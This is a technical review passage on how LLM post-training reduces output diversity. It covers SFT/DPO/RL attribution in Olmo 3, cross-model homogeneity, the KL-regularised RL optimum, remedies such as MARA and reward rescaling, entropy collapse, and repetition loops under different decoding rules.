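The earlier attributions don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher who studied only the Think line would attribute nearly all of the loss to SFT, while one who studied only the Instruct line would attribute a large share to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO did little to the Think line because SFT had left little variety for it to remove.

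The −38 figure for the Instruct line combines the effects of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so the second round raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The paper's figures show a rise on 13 of the 15 tasks.

I would be wrong to read this as a clean experiment on data, and so would anyone else.

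The two datasets differ in content, format and number of sources, and a model that has already narrowed may respond to new training data differently from a base model. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that where the loss occurs "co-varies" with the data. Still, SFT reduced variety with one dataset and restored some with another, so the method alone can't explain the loss.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models given SFT on either varied or similar solutions from one shared pool, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The tasks were puzzle-like, with answers that a program can check. With Olmo 3, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts, on kinds of task that SFT hadn't covered. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other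 solved. These results measure problems solved rather than the variety of outputs, but they show that the choice of SFT data can have effects that survive later training.

OLMo 2, an older model from the same family, lost variety more evenly across training stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety by how predictable each further answer becomes to a language model given the previous ones. By this measure, OLMo 2's variety fell at each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR) on two different sets of prompts.

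Sampling settings don't explain the Olmo 3 result. Lowering the base model's temperature from its recommended 1.0 to the study's 0.6 reduced its semantic diversity by only about 11%. Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little in other ways, so RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. These models solved 50–61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

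Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. On most tasks the answers stayed about as uniform as before, and the researchers conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, not the reasoning format. Their claim that diversity didn't recover on any task is too strong, because in their own figures semantic diversity for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summaries 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

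### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers calculated diversity across all 16 answers and then across only the correct ones. If only the first score falls after post-training, the lost variety came from mistakes, but if the second also falls, the correct answers have become more alike.

The split depended a lot on the task. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as length limits, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers. The share was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems) and under 10% on HumanEval (another programming test). These figures are uncertain, because the averages in the paper's appendix imply about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP in the final Think model. The calculation also needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so a weak base model is scored mainly on easier problems. Either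 way, IFEval has the largest share and HumanEval the smallest.

A real loss of variety makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model gained only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, which most users would prefer. Repetition does more harm when the model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the majority answer made the post-trained models less accurate.

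Counting only high-quality outputs can also change which models appear more varied. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models produced more variety than others on this measure, which excludes a base model's bad answers however much they differ from each other.

### Stories and contested questions

Stories have no correct answer to converge on. Yet on the Olmo 3 study's story prompts, the Think line's stories became much more similar, even as their wording became more varied. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

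Part of the rise in lexical diversity may come from less repetition within each text. EAD also falls when a single text repeats itself, so a repetitive base model will get a low score even if its stories differ from one another. Lexical and semantic diversity sometimes fall together, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' summaries and in OLMo 2.

A language model judge preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's about 97% of the time. The post-trained models are probably better for someone who wants one story, but they may not be better for someone who wants sixteen ideas, or for a reading public that gets most of its stories from the same system.

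The losses were among the steepest on questions about values. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, with a contradiction score of 1.04, whereas the final Instruct model scored 0.95. The researchers can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several points of view or plain inconsistency. Their measures show that answers became more similar, but not which opinions disappeared.

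Dierking and colleagues address part of this gap by separating what a model says by default from what it can say on request. A narrow default may be harmless if a user can easily override it. The researchers trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers expressing opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, to favour one side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

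The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view; only a small share were outright refusals to give it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability but left the models' default to the trained side mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided on purpose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. But the results show that a model can lose variety in a way that sampling more answers to a neutral prompt would never reveal.

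### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have a known right amount of variety, so models can be judged without treating the base model as the standard. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Each number should come up one time in eleven. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, while the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

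When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models gave answers that looked more even, and some of the larger models' answers looked more even than the base model's. This was partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, but the post-trained models' sequences most often contained none.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that was given the probabilities of their next move and chose the best reply. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tulu is an openly published recipe that applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, and Llama-Instruct is Meta's own post-trained version.

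| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT and DPO each reduced variety a lot, and the final stage reduced it only a little more. This again makes it hard to attribute the loss to one method.

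The evidence on creativity is thinner. People compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model on four topics. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness, and only once for overall preference. Across the poems, overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, training on their choices would favour pleasant poems over original ones. West and Potts used only four topics and five poems per model, so their results only suggest this.

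### Similar answers from different companies

Switching between companies' chatbots won't restore variety if they all narrow towards the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, sampling 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, measured with sentence embeddings.

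Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is alarming depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers that took different ideas from the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded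 0.8.

This weakens the original result but does not eliminate it. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that its reference figure is not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the time metaphors form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving, with many rarer comparisons making up the rest. Simple changes to the prompt, such as asking for a startling image, raised the measured variety but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

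Neither study shows that post-training caused the resemblance between different companies' models. Jiang and colleagues didn't trace the models back to their base versions, and they leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment, memorisation or text that the models had copied from each other. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so constantly may be copying human habits faithfully. Testing this would require people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

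## Why reward maximisation concentrates a model's outputs

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so some narrowing is intended. For the objective most developers use, one can calculate the output distribution of a perfectly trained model, and it is often narrower than people expect. Real training can narrow the distribution further, for other reasons.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

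Take a single prompt and let R(y) be the reward for answer y. With natural logarithms, the usual objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds the best π roughly like this:

1. Divide J by −β. Maximising J is then the same as minimising Σ π(y) {ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − R(y)/β}.
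2. Write R(y)/β as ln exp(R(y)/β) and combine the logarithms. This gives Σ π(y) ln{π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)]}.
3. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns the expression in square brackets into a probability distribution, G, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖G) − ln Z.

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best π is G itself:

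G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Training with this objective therefore amounts to copying a target distribution, which is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask how concentrated this target is. Z cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves

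G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp{[R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β}.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two poems, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. A perfectly trained model then favours the higher-scoring poem by odds of exp(0.1/β) to 1. These odds are about 1.1 to 1 at β = 1, 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1, and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, they exceed 10⁴³ to 1, so the model would in practice never write the second poem, even though a reader might barely notice the difference in quality.

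Now suppose that two answers are both correct and both earn a reward of 1, but the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The exponential term is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β, and loosening the penalty doesn't make the rarer answer more likely.

The rarer answer would become as likely as the more common one only if its reward were higher by β ln 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.022 at β = 0.01. So β determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, in which the reference model favoured the worse output by nearly 7 to 1. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

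The poem example resembles RLHF, where a reward model gives graded scores and reward maximisation magnifies tiny differences between them. The example with two correct answers resembles RLVR, where the optimum is exactly as varied, among correct answers, as the reference model that training started from. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as failures because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. But only the poem example shows a loss of variety compared with the reference model.

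### Is reverse KL to blame?

A common explanation for the narrowing is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) settles on a single solution. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

As Goodfellow pointed out for GANs, this intuition fails when a model has enough capacity to match its target. If a language model can represent G, then KL(π‖G) and KL(G‖π) both reach zero at π = G. When G favours one poem by 22,000 to 1, a model that matches G will too, whichever direction training minimises.

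It's also easy to confuse two divergences. The penalty in the objective is KL(π‖π_ref), but the objective as a whole amounts to minimising KL(π‖G). Some developers replace the penalty with forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), in the hope of covering more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't turn training into forward-KL minimisation. It changes the target to

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − R(y)],

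where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards, the odds are again 9 to 1 at every β. With the two poems, they are about 20 to 1 at β = 0.01 and about 200 to 1 at β = 0.001.

So a forward penalty can also specify a concentrated target, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. They also argue that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, not on the direction of KL. The poem example fits this second claim less well. A model that writes the second poem once in 21 attempts is far more varied than one that writes it once in 22,000, although the same β doesn't necessarily make the penalty equally strong in both formulas.

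### Paying more for rare answers

If the target is the problem, one can choose a better target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes only the rewards of answers that score above a threshold. Among these good answers, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every good answer y then earns

R(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

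At β = 0.1, the common correct answer still earns 1 and the rare one earns 1.22, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

In the simplest test, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Under ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one of the answers in all but one run, whatever the value of β. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

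The results on open-ended requests were more mixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and measured the variety of its answers to a separate set of creative prompts. In the table, RLOO is another algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The last column counts meaningfully different answers.

| Training | Score from a second reward model | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
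|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA did best on quality and on variety of wording, and the forward version may have produced more distinct answers (the standard errors are about 0.25). But semantic diversity stayed below that of the starting model and was no higher than with GRPO, possibly because MARA equalises probabilities across texts rather than ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 good poems that compare time to a river and ten that compare it to a weaver. A model that gives all 1,010 poems the same probability will write about rivers 99% of the time.

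GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a model that designs drug molecules. With MARA, the model found about 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than with the standard method. In two of the four comparisons, the gain was larger than either method's standard deviation between runs. The number of structurally distinct families of molecules didn't clearly change.

### Mode-seeking as an advantage

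Other researchers use the mode-seeking intuition to explain a benefit of reinforcement learning. Lambert describes experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained models on one task after another and found that reinforcement learning damaged earlier skills much less than SFT did. To explain this, they picture a model with one probability peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT minimises forward KL, so it stretches the model to cover the new data and pulls probability away from the old peak. Reverse KL allows training to move the new peak without moving the old one.

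*The Choice of Divergence* (2026), by contrast, observes that RLVR often causes models to lose earlier skills as well as variety, and it criticises standard objectives, including those that use the mode-seeking reverse KL. If mode-seeking can explain both keeping skills and losing them, it probably explains little about either.

Lambert also reports a study by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) that points to a more specific cause. The further a model moved from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more it forgot (R² = 0.96). The difference between reinforcement learning and SFT came entirely from whether the model learned from its own outputs or from a fixed dataset. A model's own outputs are ones to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so each update tends to change the model only slightly.

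A model can also lose variety while keeping its old skills. After training on poems, it may still be able to translate French and solve equations, but it may write the same poem every time.

### How training drives equal answers apart

In nearly every run of the experiment with 1 and 2, the model dropped one answer, usually 2, which the starting model was less likely to give. The optimum doesn't explain this. Both answers earned the same reward, so a perfectly trained model would have kept the starting model's odds between them.

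Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its destination. They leave out the KL penalty and study a simple model that has one adjustable score for each outcome and learns in very small, exact steps. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Then for any two outcomes,

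d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The probabilities appear on the right because a model that learns from its own samples reinforces an outcome only when it samples that outcome. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. But A's update is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and B's is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the odds of A over B grow even though B is just as good.

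The paper's abstract says the log-odds change in proportion to the difference in rewards, which would mean no drift between equally rewarded outcomes. The theorem differs from the abstract: it accounts for this drift and shows when it weakens. If the model is right 99% of the time and still favours A by 9 to 1, the advantage of a correct answer is only 0.01 and the log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the log-odds don't change. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but it may not get far in a finite training run.

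A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's odds. The strength of this pull depends on β, and in the experiment with 1 and 2 it evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent the outputs from concentrating.

There is some evidence of the same drift in larger tasks. *MaD-RL* (2026) starts from models trained with SFT to use several languages about equally often. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, the models moved towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, towards Spanish on another, and back towards Python on programming tasks. Differences in accuracy between the languages may have contributed, but simply removing the wrong answers would make each language's share roughly proportional to its accuracy, so small differences would shift the shares only a little.

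Sinha and colleagues cancel the drift by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. When this modified training reaches equilibrium, probabilities are proportional to rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 end up at 53% and 47%. They tested the method with the language model Gemma-3 4B on puzzles that have many valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that each trained model could find.

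| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16% | 44% |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on creative prompts, but these tasks are easier to correct. A program can tell when two graphs are the same, so it can count how often each one appears. Two stories are almost never identical, so someone would first have to decide which ones count as the same outcome. On the causal graphs, the share found ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the size of the sampled group and on a cap that stops very rare outcomes from getting huge rewards.

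Turner and Einhorn's forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* had made a related argument, using a model that can continue "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The standard update never stops raising the probability of "wedding". With a change Turner proposed, that probability settles at a little over 60%. One commenter instead blamed the example's fixed learning rate and poor exploration. Another asked about a choice between saving a life and committing murder, where one would want the model always to save the life. This second objection also applies to dividing rewards by frequency, unless the bad outcome earns no reward.

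### When the ideal target is out of reach

When answers are rewarded only for being right or wrong, G approaches the base model with all the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up as β approaches zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model. It is always right, and its correct answers are as varied as the base model's.

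Without a KL penalty, every model that is always right scores 1, whether it is the filtered model or one that gives the same correct answer every time. With the penalty, the filtered model scores highest of these, but Dymetman argues that a language model often can't match it. To do so, the language model would have to adjust its probabilities at every token so that all the possible continuations end correctly and in the right proportions, which is much harder than memorising one correct answer.

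When no available model is perfect, small values of β put accuracy far ahead of variety. For two models with accuracies μ and μ′, the difference in the objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β[KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)].

In one of Dymetman's examples, three of the five possible answers are right. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost exactly as the base model does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second model scores higher when β is below about 0.06.

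Dymetman then trained a model small enough for everything to be calculated exactly. It generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model's probabilities for the last token depend only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first.

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 in natural-log units, compared with 2.2 for nine equally likely sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained model had an entropy of 1.1 and wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases. At β = 0.1, it wrote 000 in 97% of cases, and at β = 0.01, its entropy was 0.04.

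The model's limits explain only part of this. If the middle token alone determines the last one, a model that never makes a mistake can write at most three different sequences, so perfect accuracy required the fall from nine sequences to three. But a model that kept 000, 111 and 222 would score higher than one that kept only 000, because it would be just as accurate and closer to the base model. The fall from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path of training. Dymetman found the same with a less restricted model that could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed at small β when training started from the base model, but much less when training started from a solution for a larger β.

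Dymetman recommends minimising forward KL from the filtered model instead. The direction of KL matters here because the model can't match its target. In the toy example, though, the model with the lowest forward KL was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), including Dymetman, found a similar trade-off in real language models, where divergences closer to forward KL gave more variety but somewhat less precision.

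How much this matters for large models depends on how closely they can approximate the filtered model. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks produce a filtered model that no standard language model can match exactly, but a close approximation might be good enough. This limit clearly doesn't explain the experiment with 1 and 2, since any language model can learn to give two numbers in fixed proportions. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe is a better explanation there. When a reward model gives graded scores and β is small, magnified differences in reward are the most likely cause of the concentration.

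### Entropy collapse and lost answers

RLVR researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that pass@1 often improves while pass@k gets worse. For instance, a base model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time, and the trained model might always solve one and never the other. Average pass@1 would rise from 30% to 50%, but pass@10 would fall from 97% to 50%.

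With right-or-wrong rewards, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every training problem, so pass@k on those problems would rise or stay the same for every k. A fall in pass@k must therefore come from imperfect training, the model's limits or poor transfer to new problems.

"Entropy collapse" is measured differently, as a sharp fall in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during training. Once the model is nearly certain of every token, its attempts at a problem are almost identical, and reinforcement learning has nothing new to reward. Researchers therefore monitor entropy for signs that exploration has stopped.

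Entropy counts every difference between texts, including differences in wording. If each text leads to one final answer, then

H(text) = H(answer) + H(text | answer),

where H is entropy and the last term is the variety among texts that reach the same answer. A model that has 1,000 equally likely ways of explaining one answer has about 10 bits of entropy and no variety of answers. A model that recites one of two memorised solutions, each 500 tokens long, has only 1 bit, or 0.002 bits per token. Its entropy has collapsed by any ordinary standard, but it still gives two answers equally often.

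Sinha and colleagues found that a model's variety of destinations and its variety of paths don't always go together. Their grid world had two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went almost only to the first, despite an entropy bonus. With rescaled rewards, the model kept visiting both destinations, though it used only a few of the paths to each. An entropy bonus can't be relied on to preserve distinct answers, because a model can also earn it by varying its route to the same answer.

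### One formula and two verdicts

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to plant errors in mathematical solutions and another to catch them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and prove in an appendix that such penalties prevent mode collapse. The proof derives the same optimum as above. If the reference model gives every action a nonzero probability, multiplying by an exponential can't make any of those probabilities zero, because an exponential is always positive. They conclude that the model can't collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

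GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective is designed to collapse. The algebra in both papers is correct, but they use "collapse" differently. Juneja and colleagues mean that some outputs become impossible, while GX-Chen and colleagues mean that some good outputs become unlikely. The table applies both meanings to the earlier examples and includes a comparison with the reference model.

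| Example | Has any answer become impossible? | Are all good answers likely? | Has variety fallen from the reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely poems, rewards 1.0 and 0.9, β = 0.01 | No | No, if 0.9 counts as good | Yes |
| Two correct answers, reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, any β | No | Depends on whether 10% counts as likely | No |

The definition in the proof is too weak to be useful for language models. Language models give every token a nonzero probability by construction, so none of them could collapse in this sense. Even Dymetman's toy model would not count as collapsed when it wrote 000 in 99.6% of cases. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring actions as the penalty weakens, but a developer who read only the corollary might conclude that even a very small KL penalty keeps outputs varied.

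GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is closer to what users care about, but they call it informal and set no threshold for a "high" probability. *PacGAN*'s definition of (ε, δ)-mode collapse requires numerical thresholds. If the reference model takes the place of the real data, the second poem has probability 0.5 under the reference model and less than 0.00005 under the optimum, so the optimum exhibits (0.00005, 0.5)-mode collapse.

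## Repetition loops within a single text

A text is in a loop if, from some point on, it keeps repeating the same sequence of tokens. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define this precisely. Let w(t) be the token at position t. The text loops with cycle length n if there is a position T such that

w(t) = w(t + n) for every t ≥ T.

The definition mentions only one text, so it has no bearing on how much a model's texts differ from each other.

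Generated texts are finite, so researchers have to decide how much repetition counts as a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) counted a text as looping if a phrase of two or more tokens occurred at least three times at its end. Other studies measure the share of two-word or four-word sequences that duplicate another in the same text. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

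### One model, with and without loops

Holtzman and colleagues worked with GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and the researchers changed only the decoding rule, which turns next-token probabilities into text. They compared these rules:

- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest next token.
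- Beam search keeps several partial texts, for instance 16. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token and keeps the 16 likeliest results.
- Pure sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

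In the earlier example of pets, a nucleus with p = 0.9 contains dog, cat and fish. Rabbit and tortoise drop out, and rescaling gives the remaining three probabilities of 44%, 33% and 22%. If one token had a probability of 95%, the nucleus would contain only that token, whereas top-k sampling always keeps k candidates.

The table also includes Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's wording overlaps with that of the others. A higher score means less variety across texts.

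| Decoding rule | Texts that ended in a loop | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 0.28 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 0.31 |

GPT-2 looped in about three-quarters of its texts with greedy decoding but almost never with pure sampling, which produced texts at least as varied as human ones.

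Self-BLEU and the rate of looping tend to rise together, though not proportionally, because rules that favour likely tokens affect both. Beam search and low-temperature top-k had the same Self-BLEU, but beam search looped three times as often.

Chatbots can show the opposite combination, with no loops within a reply but little variety across replies. The stock replies text-davinci-002 gave about whether bugs are real were fluent and free of loops. Fine-tuning can even reduce loops while it narrows a model's answers. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of duplicate word pairs in text from a version of Llama 2 fell from 48% to 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. The paper didn't measure variety across answers, but SFT of this general kind reduced it in the Olmo 3 study. A developer who tracked only repetition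 within texts would have seen an improvement in both cases.

### How a loop sustains itself

A typical loop under greedy decoding develops like this:

1. The model writes a sentence made up of likely tokens.
2. A later sentence starts with the same few words. These words now match an earlier passage, and the token that followed them there becomes more likely.
3. If that token is the likeliest at every step, greedy decoding copies the whole sentence.
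4. The text now contains two copies, which makes a third still more likely.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability when the text already contained "I love oranges". They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeating each up to 100 times.

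After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens had become more likely. Their probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The rise was faster for sentences that were likely to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce. The random strings showed the effect too, so a phrase doesn't need to make sense for repetition to make it more likely.

Sampling usually escapes a loop because every token is another chance to depart from the repeated sentence. Suppose the sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding copies the sentence every time. Sampling copies all ten tokens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and produces five copies in a row only 0.5% of the time. But if repetition has raised each token's probability to 0.99, the chance of five more copies is about 60%.

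Lowering the temperature makes copying much more likely. If one other token holds the remaining 10%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the copied token's probability from 0.9 to 0.988 and the chance of copying the whole sentence from 35% to 88%.

### The decoding rule and the training objective

Holtzman and colleagues blame repetition loops on decoding rules that search for the most likely text. People avoid stating the obvious, so human writing often includes words that are hard to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 12.4 on human text but 1.5 on text it generated by greedy decoding. A better search for likely text would therefore make the repetition worse.

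Their table leaves little doubt that changing the decoding rule can start or stop loops in the same model. It doesn't explain why the most likely text is a loop rather than dull text that doesn't repeat.

Nucleus sampling mostly addresses the gibberish that results when pure sampling picks very unlikely tokens, rather than loops. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that dropping tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. This helps explain why dropping unlikely tokens works, but pure sampling already produced fewer loops than nucleus sampling.

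Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the usual training objective, which maximises the likelihood of the training text. They argue that it pays too little attention to which token ranks first, and that it trains the model to predict single tokens, not to write whole passages. Their alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty. If x is the correct next token and C is the set of other tokens that have already appeared, the loss at each step is

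−log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over every c in C,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large when the model gives a high probability to a wrong token from earlier in the text. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations, and training lowers the probability of tokens that belong to repeated sequences.

The share of duplicate four-word sequences in 100-word continuations fell from 44% to 6% with greedy decoding and from 52% to 1.3% with beam search, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. With the further stage alone, perplexity was 25.4 and the share with greedy decoding was 14%. So two models can predict ordinary text about equally well even though one repeats itself about three times as much as the other.

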